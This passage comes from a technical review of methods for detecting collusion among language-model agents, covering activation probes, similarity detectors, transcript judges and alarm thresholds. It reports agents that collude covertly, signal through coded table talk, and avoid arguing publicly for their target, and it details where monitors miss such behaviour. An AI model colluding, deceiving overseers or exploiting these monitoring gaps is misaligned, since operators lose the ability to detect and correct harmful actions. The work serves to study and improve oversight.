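With two colluders among eight agents, one of the 28 pairs is colluding, 12 are mixed and 15 are honest. Raising the colluding pair's similarity by 0.04 would raise the average across all pairs by 0.0014, compared with 0.0067 on a committee of four. A fall of about 0.003 in each mixed pair's similarity would cancel this increase.

Rose and colleagues nevertheless got an AUROC of 1.00 on blackjack with eight players and two colluders. The mixed pairs probably account for most of that result, since the average includes 12 of them and only one colluding pair.

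The average also discards the information about which agents are unusual. A committee whose six similarities are all 0.88 gets the same result as the one in the second row of the table. In fact, it is possible to calculate the average without comparing any two agents. Scale each agent's activations to a length of 1, average them, and call the length of the result R. For n agents, the average similarity is

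S = (nR² − 1)/(n − 1).

For Agents A and B in the first example, R² is 0.9 and the formula again gives 0.8. Activation Alignment therefore measures how tightly the whole group clusters around its average. It cannot show how the group divides into subgroups, so it cannot identify the colluders.

### Similarity at one moment and correlation over time

Activation Alignment does not measure statistical correlation, which is the tendency of two agents' activations to rise and fall together over many observations.

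The earlier example with random bits, where the two colluders' outputs always match, shows the difference. If one activation is +1 when an agent's bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, it might look like this over four rounds:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (colluder) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B (colluder) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C (honest) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
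| D (honest) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The colluders have a correlation of 1 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0. But averaging each agent's activations over the rounds gives zero for every agent, and in the last round alone, Agent D matches the colluders as well as they match each other. Activation Alignment uses the average on CORE and the last round on TRANSFER and STEGO, so it would miss this kind of collusion on all three.

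Measuring correlation requires many rounds. If two agents' activations are independent and normally distributed, any one activation has a 14% chance of correlating above 0.9 between them over three rounds, the number of public discussion rounds on CORE. Over ten rounds, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Even then, about one of the 5,120 activations at one layer of Qwen3-32B would exceed 0.9 by chance for each pair of agents.

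### Allowing for what honest agents share

More rounds would not solve another problem, which is that honest agents' activations may move together because they all react to the same conversation.

Economists face the same difficulty when they look for bid rigging. Two road builders' bids may rise together only because asphalt has become more expensive. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding between Competition and Collusion*, test whether firms' bids are still related after accounting for publicly known information about costs. If the firms are competing, their bids should no longer be related.

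Suppose two firms' bids each have a correlation of 0.8 with public costs. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two firms' bids. If the actual correlation between them is 0.80, the correlation that remains after adjusting for costs is (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.44, and it needs another explanation.

That explanation might be collusion or something innocent that the economist did not measure, such as a shared supplier. A monitor of AI agents would have to adjust for the task, the conversation and any private information that agents legitimately share, which Activation Alignment does not do. One way to adjust would be to replay the conversation to a copy of each agent with honest instructions, subtract the copy's activations from the agent's, and compare what remains across agents.

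Cosine similarity has an older use in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model by sending in updates based on their own data. An attacker can create many fake clients to push the model in a chosen direction. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) describes a defence that reduces the influence of clients whose updates have unusually high cosine similarity. The defence assumes that honest clients have different data, so their updates vary more than those of fake clients with a common goal.

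Committees of language models often lack that variety, because honest agents tend to run on the same model and read the same conversation. Colluders may also divide up the work, as they do in the stock scenarios, so they may not resemble each other more than the honest agents do.

### Comparing each pair with the other agents

J-PACT, a method by Molinari and Bettineschi, looks for pairs of agents that share more with each other than with the rest of the group. It does not need labelled examples of collusion.

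J-PACT first translates an agent's activations into words. It uses a matrix, the average Jacobian, that estimates how a small change at a middle layer would affect the model's final layer. This gives each word or piece of a word its own direction in the middle layer's activations. J-PACT then approximates the agent's activations as a weighted sum of at most 25 of these directions. The weights show which concepts the model is ready to express, even if it does not write them.

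Suppose the concept "conceal" makes up 16% of the total weight for Agent A, 9% for Agent B, 1% for Agent C and none for Agent D. J-PACT proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how strongly A and B share the concept by taking the geometric mean of their percentages, √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12.
2. It does the same for the four pairs that link A or B to an outsider. The results are 0.04 for A and C, 0.03 for B and C, and 0 for the two pairs with D, so the average is 0.0175.
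3. It subtracts this average from the first result, which leaves about 0.10. If the difference were negative, it would count as zero.

By contrast, if "pump" makes up 16% of every agent's total, the result is 0.16 − 0.16 = 0. The whole committee is discussing infusion pumps, so sharing that concept is not suspicious. J-PACT averages each pair's results over concepts, layers and rounds, and uses the pair with the highest average as the result for the run.

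Subtracting the outsiders also avoids the problem with the direction of change in Activation Alignment. In the earlier table of similarities, the colluding pair exceeds the average mixed pair by 0.08 when the mixed pairs become less similar and by 0.03 when they become more similar, so the difference stays positive even though the overall average moves in opposite directions.

However, the honest pair can stand out too. When the mixed similarities fall to 0.86, the honest pair's similarity exceeds them by 0.04 because the colluders have moved away. On a committee of four, Molinari and Bettineschi therefore count a pair as correctly located if J-PACT picks either the two colluders or the two honest agents. J-PACT met this standard in 99% of the runs it detected. An operator would know how the committee divides into pairs, but not which pair to replace.

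The table compares the AUROCs of J-PACT, NARCBench's supervised probes, and a simpler method that looks for collusion-related words in the pair's activations. The figures are averages over four models.

| Part of NARCBench | J-PACT | Collusion-related words | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| TRANSFER | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| STEGO | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing agents helped on CORE, where J-PACT beat the word-based method on all four models. It added nothing on STEGO, because looking for suspicious words was already enough.

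J-PACT did little better than guessing on TRANSFER. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so that only a colluding pair would share something that other pairs don't. But in a code review with one developer and three reviewers, two honest reviewers may share concepts because they have the same role. J-PACT also had only one observation per agent on TRANSFER, compared with three on CORE and seven on STEGO.

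Molinari and Bettineschi also examined the concepts themselves in runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, looking for words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse just before each agent replied. In 35 of 50 CORE collusion runs, the two colluders shared such a concept that neither honest agent had. Only 4 of the 50 control runs had such a pair. But the concepts were also common in individual colluders, appearing in 86 of 100, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when given honest instructions. The colluders therefore do share concepts, but a monitor could detect much of the evidence without comparing agents.

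### How two agents read the same message

A researcher could also test whether colluders process the same text differently by comparing two agents' deception scores while they read the same message. In the blackjack game, for example, the two agents could be the partner who knows the code and an honest player.

The message's wording could not explain a gap between their scores. But although this test compares agents, it still depends on the deception probe, because the gap is

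s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)·d,

where d is the deception direction. The test would therefore measure only the part of the difference that lies along d. If the partner's activations differed from an honest player's at right angles to that direction, the gap would be zero. Activation Alignment could respond to such a difference, but it would not show which agent understood the signal.

A gap alone would not prove that the partner was decoding the message, because the partner's different instructions might raise its score on any text. A better comparison would include messages with no signal, or a partner that had learned the wrong code.

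Molinari and Bettineschi provide more direct evidence of decoding. They first identified the words that typically appear in the partner's activations when the card count is negative, neutral or high. At the end of the signalling player's message, the words for the correct range appeared in 41% of negative hands, 54% of neutral hands and 62% of high hands. When the same agent had honest instructions, the words for any given range appeared in at most 10% of hands. General suspicion or secrecy would not explain why the words matched the count.

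They then swapped the strengths of two directions in the partner's activations, one for "hot" (NARCBench's label for a high count) and one for "negative". Without the swap, the partner read 2% of negative hands as high. An exact swap raised this to 30%, and a stronger version raised it to 57%. Equally strong swaps between the directions for random pairs of words had almost no effect. These results support the first premise of Activation Alignment, that a hidden signal changes how its recipient processes the text. They do not show that average similarity is a good way to measure that change.

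### Distance from normal activations

AcMAS, the detector by Xu and colleagues, also uses cosine similarity, but it compares each agent with a fixed standard of normal behaviour. It collects activations from normal runs, scales each list to a length of 1 and averages them into a prototype, μ. For a new agent with activations h, it calculates

δ = 1 − (h/|h|)·μ

and flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12. The activations come from the model's final layer at the last token of the agent's response.

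AcMAS measures each agent's distance from a prototype and does not compare agents with each other. Suppose the prototype is (1, 0), Agent A's activations are (0.8, 0.6) and Agent B's are (0.8, −0.6). Both agents have a cosine distance of 0.20 from the prototype, so AcMAS flags both. If B's activations were identical to A's, the cosine similarity between A and B would rise from 0.28 to 1, but B's distance from the prototype would still be 0.20 and AcMAS would give the same result.

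Other agents can affect the result indirectly when agents work in synchronised rounds. AcMAS then updates the prototype after each round, giving a 30% weight to the activations of agents it did not flag. This improved its performance in one test, but AcMAS still compares each agent with an average rather than with any particular agent.

Xu and colleagues report that compromised agents' activations tend to be closer to one another than to those of normal agents, which they attribute to malicious reasoning spreading through messages. Their detection rule does not use this clustering, though a relational detector could.

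They tested AcMAS on hidden instructions in an agent's input, manipulated tool outputs and false information planted in an agent's memory. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, and it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents. None of these attacks requires two agents to collude, so the results are weak evidence of how well AcMAS detects collusion. Mohsin and Rahman later tested a reimplementation of AcMAS, which flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of agents that had refused to collude.

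A fixed prototype can also fail when the agents' task changes. Xu and colleagues built one from 100 normal runs of a question-answering task and applied it to agents using software tools, and AcMAS flagged every normal agent. Adding 100 normal runs of the new task to the average made no difference, and it took 300 to lower the false alarm rate to 7%. The researchers note that building a new prototype from scratch would take only 50 to 100 runs, but an operator would first have to notice that the task had changed.

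## Whether the detectors read an instruction, a decision or coordination

Rose and colleagues gave a brief to every colluder in NARCBench and to no honest agent. A detector that separates the two groups could be responding to the brief, to an agent's decision to act on it, or to the coordination between partners. These nearly always occur together in the benchmark, so even an AUROC of 1.00 does not show which one the detector responds to. In the first version of their study, they proposed a control that would help, in which an agent knows about the scheme but is instructed not to take part, and left it to future work.

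Deception probes for single models have the same problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train them. The researchers give the model an honest or a dishonest system prompt, follow it with the same factual statement in both cases, and train the probe to predict which prompt the model received. The label therefore records the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often it also records whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

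½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the agreement is ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. If it always lies when told to, the agreement is 1, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. The training data then fit both properties equally well, so they don't determine which one a probe learns. In the paper's game, probes trained on instructions did not rank actual lying consistently.

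The same formula applies to collusion. The revised version of NARCBench keeps only the CORE collusion runs in which both briefed agents followed the brief, so having the brief and acting on it always occur together in the training data.

### Agents that receive the brief and refuse

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman published a benchmark that includes the missing control. It has 2,500 committee runs and 1,476 code-review runs. The 2,500 appears to exclude 700 control runs and 1,100 runs in which agents make their own choice. The committees discuss the 50 scenarios from CORE for four public rounds and then vote. In most types of run, the researchers give extra instructions to at least one agent, and at most all but one, in the first, second or third round.

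| Type of run | What the selected agents receive | Runs | All selected agents voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The brief, and a private channel if there are at least two of them | 1,000 | 41% |
| Declined brief | The same brief and private invitation, plus a note that they have decided to refuse | 300 | 4% |
| Honest coordination | An honest reason to work together, and a private channel | 600 | 2% |
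| Open preference | A reason to prefer the target, which they may disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing, but the chair publicly favours the target on cost | 150 | – |
| Lone deceivers | The brief, with instructions to act alone | 300 | 43% |
| Control | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | The brief and invitation, plus a note that the decision is theirs | 900 | – |
| Honest free choice | The honest reason, plus a note that the decision is theirs | 200 | – |

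The target is the option the colluders want, but the evidence favours the other one. In code review, the agents decide whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. The colluders want to approve it and have a cover story that sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off.

Mohsin and Rahman added the lookalike groups because a first version of their benchmark was too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged every lone briefed agent, even though these agents had no one to collude with. They also wrote each type of instruction in five ways and tested every probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

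Separating colluders from ordinary honest agents proves little, because a classifier can do it without reading activations. In one of their checks, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from these control agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from decliners was 0.54, close to chance.

### Published detectors and decliners

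Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe using Rose and colleagues' method, with only colluding agents and the honest agents around them as training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing, when it had to distinguish colluding agents from agents that declined to collude, and 0.60 when it had to distinguish them from agents that coordinated honestly. It had learned to recognise agents with a secret brief, regardless of what they did with it.

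This makes the probe nearly useless as an alarm when some agents refuse. A 1% false alarm rate allows 19 alarms among the benchmark's 1,900 runs without collusion. If the 300 runs with decliners score just like collusion runs, and all other runs without collusion score lower, the threshold must be high enough that only 19 of the 300 trigger an alarm. The probe would then catch about 19/300, or 6%, of the collusion runs. Its actual recall was 6%, and a probe trained on the original NARCBench data caught 7%.

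AcMAS, which measures how far an agent's activations are from a normal prototype, had the same weakness. Xu and colleagues had not released their code, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of the detection step.

| Group | Share of agents that AcMAS flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Decliners | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Control agents | 19% |

The reimplemented detector may be less accurate than the original, which wrongly flagged only 4% to 7% of normal agents in its own tests. But a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the whole result, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and it was 0.93 for colluders against control agents but only 0.57 for colluders against decliners.

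For AcMAS, this depends partly on the detector's purpose. Xu and colleagues wanted to find agents that an attacker had compromised, for instance through a harmful system prompt, and an operator may want to know about any agent that has received such a prompt. Suppose someone hides an instruction to favour Supplier B in a bid that the hospital's committee reads. A detector that responds to the instruction would help the operator, who does not know it is there. But it would also flag agents that read the instruction and ignored it, so the operator could not tell from the alarm which agents to replace.

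### Removing the brief

One remedy is to include decliners in the training data, as Mohsin and Rahman did for their "hard-negative" probe. This probe, the one that caught 86% of collusion attempts with Peak Suspicion, separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00.

The result may not show that the probe detects a decision, because decliners have an extra sentence in their prompts. A probe could score perfectly by checking for a brief without a refusal note. To test this, the researchers removed the brief and the private messages, ran the same public messages through the model again, and recorded the new activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

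They repeated the test in three other settings. Without the brief, the AUROC was 0.75 for code review, 0.77 for committees running Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for committees running Mistral-Small-24B. They had decided beforehand that a full replication required an AUROC of at most 0.75, which only code review met. The brief therefore accounts for most of the separation, but more of it seems to remain without the brief in other models.

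Work on single models supports the same conclusion. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that reveals a behaviour, such as a system prompt or written reasoning, lowers a probe's AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

The fall to 0.61 does not prove that the original activations lacked any trace of a decision. Removing the brief also removes any goal that existed only because of it, and the model then processes a message as if an ordinary committee member had written it. The test measures what the probe can detect from the public messages alone, using a kind of input that was absent from the probe's training data.

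Two other tests avoid this difficulty by leaving the brief in place. In some collusion runs, the briefed agents made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs where the agents acted on the brief and 5% of the runs with decliners. In the free-choice runs, where all the selected agents had the same kind of prompt, the probe ranked agents that joined above those that refused with an AUROC of 0.86. But agents that refused scored an average of 2.2 standard deviations above a normal message, compared with 4.9 for those that joined. The score therefore reflects both the prompt and the choice, and the prompt alone raises it substantially.

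However, the probe does more than match words. It detected 86% of the committee attempts, while a word-count classifier with access to the agents' prompts and private messages detected 49%. The activations seem to represent the brief in a way that depends less on its exact wording.

### When the vote gives the answer away

The timing of the test can also inflate a detector's results. Mohsin and Rahman call a collusion attempt successful if every colluder votes for the target. After the vote, a rule that flags any run with a vote for the target separates successful collusion from other runs with an AUROC of 0.990, without using a model or activations. Before the vote, the same rule has no votes to check, so it detects no collusion.

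Two language-model judges also performed better after the vote, each with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.67 before it. The researchers therefore score every attempt before the vote. Code review was less vulnerable because honest boards also approve some changes. The vote rule still ranked those runs well, with an AUROC of 0.98, but caught only 15% of the collusion at a 1% false alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench's CORE results share this problem. That is uncertain, because the revised version states in one place that CORE activations come from the three discussion rounds and in another that they come from the final phase. The concern is clearer for TRANSFER, where Rose and colleagues use each agent's final response. In code review, that response includes a vote to approve the code or request changes. Honest reviewers almost always spot the flaw in the code, so a vote to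 approve is strong evidence of collusion even without the activations.

### A probe trained on free choices

Mohsin and Rahman trained a "decision probe" on the free-choice runs to find out whether activations contain the decision. Every selected agent in these runs had the brief, so the probe could not use the brief's presence to separate agents that joined from those that refused. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly trains probes on spontaneous as well as instructed deception, but in single models.

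The main version of the probe learned from 674 agents that both agreed in private and voted for the target, and 560 that refused. The table compares its AUROC with that of the hard-negative probe.

| Comparison | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and decliners, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
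| Colluders and honest coordinators, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The 0.93 is informative because the decision probe's training data contained no refusal notes. The 0.73 suggests that some evidence of the decision remains in the public messages and the way the model processes them. When joining is defined more loosely, by votes alone, the two figures fall to 0.81 and 0.62.

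Even the 0.98 may depend heavily on text. When an agent has agreed in private, its context contains that agreement, and a probe can detect it there without detecting any separate internal commitment. Mohsin and Rahman found that the decision probe's worst false alarms were honest coordinators, and they conclude that it responds more to private agreement than to covert intent.

The decision probe also works poorly as an alarm. It caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and 45% after the researchers added several kinds of honest agents to its training data. With the strict labels, increasing the number of training examples of agents that joined from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

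### A goal in the weights

Mohsin and Rahman also tested agents that had a collusive goal but no brief. They fine-tuned the agents' model by training two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. They trained one on the replies of colluders that had acted on their brief, with the brief removed, and the other on the replies of honest coordinators. They then ran committees on ten new scenarios. All agents had the same honest instructions, and the selected agents also had a neutral invitation to talk in private.

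The training changed the agents' behaviour. In a pilot, agents with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, whereas agents with the honest adapter or the original model never did. The main test had about 100 runs of each kind. The table shows how well different monitors separated agents with the collusive adapter from those with the honest one.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hard-negative probe | 0.995 |
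| Decision probe | 0.93 |
| Word-count classifier trained on these runs | 0.81 |
| Classifier based on which option each agent supports in public | 0.76 |

The probes did well even on messages written before any selected agent had argued for the target in public. On these 474 messages, the hard-negative probe had an AUROC of 0.991 and the decision probe 0.89. The researchers then also excluded messages written after an agent had argued for the target in private, which left 133. On those, the hard-negative probe scored 0.97, but the decision probe fell to 0.67, with a confidence interval that included chance.

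This is the best evidence that the hard-negative probe can detect something other than an instruction, but it is less clear what it detects. The collusive adapter learned from colluders' replies, so the probe may be detecting their style of writing or reasoning. The honest adapter controls for the general effects of fine-tuning but not for that style. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge this, and add that the agents learned something closer to coordinated sabotage than to collusion with a motive, since the only available goal was to push the option that the evidence did not support.

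The scores were also hard to turn into a reliable alarm. At the threshold chosen on the main benchmark, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with the collusive adapter, but also 21% of runs with the honest adapter and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

Results for single models are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On five of the models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997. The worst result was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform in mathematics, but it rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Mohsin and Rahman report that *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 when probes trained on generic examples were used to detect behaviour trained into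 the weights. Mohsin and Rahman trained their own probes on the same task as the test, which is easier.

### A possible explanation

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that their probe mainly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. This would explain why agents that refuse to collude score low, and why agents that are told to collude and don't refuse, but take no action, often score high.

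An intervention gives the idea some support. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations as they wrote, collusion succeeded in 26% of runs, compared with 41% normally and 43% when they erased a random direction. The model seems to use this direction when it colludes. But adding the direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled the text. If the direction represented the agent's instructions, erasing it would also make the agent follow them less well, so the experiment does not fully establish whether the direction represents a goal or an instruction.

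The study reports other limits. One person wrote all the scenarios and wordings, and the agents ran on only three open-weight models. An automatic check suggested that no agent acted on the brief in 15% of the collusion runs, and that agents sided with the target in 24% of the runs with decliners, mostly in private. Nobody checked these runs by hand. The probe also performed at chance on collusion that no one had instructed.

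### What transfer to new tasks can show

In both versions, Rose and colleagues argue that their probe's success on TRANSFER and STEGO is evidence that it detects more than prompt artefacts. They trained the probe on committees, and the prompts for stock analysts or blackjack players look quite different, so a probe that had only memorised the committee briefs should have failed on the new tasks.

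The argument rules out the simplest artefact, but in the new settings it is still only the colluders who have a secret instruction. The prompts describe the colluding stock analysts as "secretly coordinating" with a partner and the blackjack colluders as "secretly part of a card counting team". A probe that had learned to recognise secret instructions in general would succeed on all of these tasks.

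Mohsin and Rahman's results show that a probe can transfer well even if it mostly detects the instruction. Their hard-negative probe, which depended heavily on the brief, had an AUROC of 0.994 when trained on committees and tested on code review, and 0.966 in the other direction. Rose and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that the fall in AUROC from 1.00 on CORE to 0.84 on TRANSFER reflects a mixture of robust and dataset-specific features.

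A small replication with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found that the wording of the CORE prompts reveals whether they tell agents to collude. The researchers took 200 prompts, half with instructions to collude and half with honest ones. A classifier based on how often each word appears clearly separated the two groups of system prompts, even after the researchers removed the agents' names and cut all the prompts to the same length. Words naming the targeted option helped the classifier most, because only the collusion instructions state which option to push.

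The linear probes did much worse than the word counts. Their AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, depending on the layer, and between 0.55 and 0.63 when each probe was tested on a held-out scenario. So a clear difference between prompts does not guarantee that a probe can detect it in the activations. The model was much smaller than the ones Rose and colleagues used. The labels also recorded only the instruction, so some of the "colluders" may not have behaved differently. The replication shows that a shortcut exists in the prompts, but it is weak evidence about what the successful probes on larger models rely on.

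### How transcript monitors perform

The case for using activations depends partly on how much a monitor can learn from the text. In the first version of their paper, Rose and colleagues concluded that text monitoring fails on the blackjack game, because a language-model judge flagged similar shares of collusion and control runs. In the revised version, they tested more judges on 20 collusion runs and 20 control runs.

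| Judge | Information about what to look for | Collusion runs caught | Control runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the card-counting threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from CORE | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-4 31B | None | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
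| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from CORE | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The perfect score shows that the table talk contains enough evidence to detect the collusion. The examples used different codes from the test runs, so the judge could not have looked up the signals in them. But it had to know what kind of scheme to expect, and an operator often won't know that.

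Rose and colleagues consider the comparison using CORE examples fairer, because the probes also learned only from CORE. With these examples, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 55% of the collusion, while the activation methods ranked the runs almost perfectly with Qwen3-32B. But the comparison still favours the probes, because a colluder's activations reflect a system prompt that places it on a card-counting team, and the judge never sees that prompt. Twenty control runs are also too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate.

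Transcript monitors did poorly on Mohsin and Rahman's committees too. The table shows the results before the vote.

| Monitor | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-negative probe | 86% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the task | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% | 0.67 |

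Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, to find out whether reading the messages better would help. Three people also labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the model's on 97% of them. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. In code review the share was 52%.

Most attempts without a public argument for the target failed. They made up only 19% of the successful committee attempts (about 78 of 412), compared with about 84% of the failed ones. The hard-negative probe still caught 77% of them. It is debatable whether it should raise an alarm in these cases, since some of the agents may never have done anything harmful. The warning would probably be welcome to an operator who wants to act before the vote, but it would not be enough as evidence of wrongdoing.

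The researchers then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round, and they describe its results as an upper bound on what the public record reveals. It caught 5% of committee attempts and 36% of those in code review. The 5% is better understood as a limit on monitors that consider only which option each agent supports, not on all transcript monitors. The word-count classifier and the Mistral judge can also use tone, hedging and choice of words, and they caught 20% and 25%.

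Public support for the target is weak evidence of collusion. In one run, a committee had to decide whether to fix security flaws in voting software before an election. Two members privately agreed to present the limits of a demonstrated attack as a practical barrier. One of them then argued publicly that waiting for the vendor was sounder, which an honest expert might also have said.

### Testing for coordination itself

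A detector could respond to agents' decisions and still be unable to tell partners from agents that deceive independently. The most direct test of whether it detects coordination would compare these two cases. Two agents would receive the same brief in every run, but in one group of runs they would plan together, and in the other each would believe it was acting alone. The public task, the target and the number of deceivers would also be the same, so a detector that scored the partners higher would have to be using something related to their partnership.

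A collusion detector might only be detecting that an agent has a partner's name or a private conversation in its context. Researchers could check for this by swapping colluders between two runs of the same scenario, so that each pair consists of two real colluders with the same kind of instructions but different private plans. If the detector uses the match between the partners' plans, its score should fall. Swapping agents also mixes two conversations, which could itself change the score, so the researchers would need to do the same with honest agents and compare the effects.

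Such a test must include honest coordinators, which plan together without colluding, because a detector that responded only to coordination would flag them too.

Mohsin and Rahman's results do not settle whether the detectors respond to an instruction, a decision or coordination. Some of their collusion runs have only one briefed agent, which is not collusion under any definition that requires two agents, so a monitor can score well on their benchmark without detecting a partnership. They created 300 runs with lone deceivers but left them out of both the training data and the main comparison. They report that they chose middle layers because probes on deeper layers flagged almost every lone deceiver. Neither they nor Rose and colleagues report an AUROC for distinguishing colluding partners from independent deceivers.

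J-PACT, the method by Molinari and Bettineschi, comes closer to detecting coordination because it looks for concepts that a pair of agents shares beyond what the rest of the group shares. The researchers compare it to a statistical test for exam cheating, which looks for suspicious matches between two students' answers. But colluders in CORE have similar secret instructions, and these alone could give them shared concepts, so two agents deceiving independently under the same instructions might look just as suspicious.

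The blackjack game offers more direct evidence of communication. In the first version, Rose and colleagues compared how agents processed the same coded message in 39 hands. The partner who knew the code had an average deception score of 0.29, while the honest players averaged −1.41. The partner also had a different system prompt, which may explain the difference. Rose and colleagues write that the difference appears specifically at the words that carry the signal, but the averages cover the whole message, so they cannot show where the difference arises.

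Molinari and Bettineschi found that the partner's activations matched the particular card count. This is stronger evidence because the partner's instructions did not contain the count, so it had to come from the signalling player's message or from the cards on the table. But the finding does not show that any of the group-level detectors uses the content of a covert message.

Rose and colleagues note in the revised version that CORE would let them rerun conversations with some messages removed, and they plan to use this to test whether communication causes the harmful actions. Colluding agents could be compared with independent deceivers sooner, because Mohsin and Rahman's lone-deceiver runs and the script for regenerating the activations are public. The lone-deceiver runs appear to use the same range of group sizes as the collusion runs, so many should contain two or more agents deceiving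 the same committee separately.

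## From a score to an alarm

Each method above produces one score for the group, and an operator needs a threshold to turn that score into an alarm. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists, as in the earlier example of Detector A.

In the revised version of their study, Rose and colleagues measured recall at a 1% false alarm rate with Llama-3.1-70B, the model on which their methods worked best. On TRANSFER, the best method, Deception Split, had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected only 38% of the collusion. On STEGO, Activation Alignment detected all the collusion.

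Both figures depend on very few honest control runs, 36 in TRANSFER and 20 in STEGO. With so few, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and a single unusual control run can determine how much collusion a method catches. A detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have an underlying false alarm rate of up to about 8%.

Mohsin and Rahman make the same point about NARCBench. In their analysis of its released data, the best method for each model caught only 17% to 23% of the collusion on TRANSFER, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85. They pooled the six work settings, whereas Rose and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each setting and averaged them. Pooling is closer to what an operator faces when using one threshold for every kind of work.

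When collusion is rare, even a detector with high recall produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that two of the hospital group's 2,000 daily committee runs involve collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's hard-negative probe has 86% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, so the hospital would get about 20 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. Only 8% of its alarms would be real. The researchers also tested a 0.1% false alarm rate, using 3,894 runs without collusion, and recall fell to 70%. At that rate, the hospital would get about two false alarms a day, and roughly 40% of its alarms would be real.

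### Setting a threshold from honest runs

An operator may have no examples of real collusion but thousands of honest runs. Split-conformal calibration, which Mohsin and Rahman use, needs only the honest ones. The operator scores m honest runs that played no part in training the detector and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

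k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 honest runs and a 1% target, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest honest score. If a new honest run resembles the other 99, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to score highest, and the new run has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, so the operator doesn't have to assume that they are normal.

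The 1% is an average over all the sets of honest runs that the operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this average may not satisfy someone who has to rely on a single set. If the 99 runs happen to be unusually calm discussions, the threshold will be too low for as long as the operator uses it. The table shows how likely a seriously wrong threshold is.

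| Honest runs | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Chance that the true rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None possible | – |
| 99 | Highest honest score | 14% |
| 299 | Third-highest | 6% |
| 1,900 | 19th-highest | Below 0.1% |

An operator can get a stronger guarantee by choosing a higher threshold, but this lowers recall. With 299 honest runs, for example, setting the threshold at the highest score instead of the third-highest gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the same trade-off for anomaly detectors in general.

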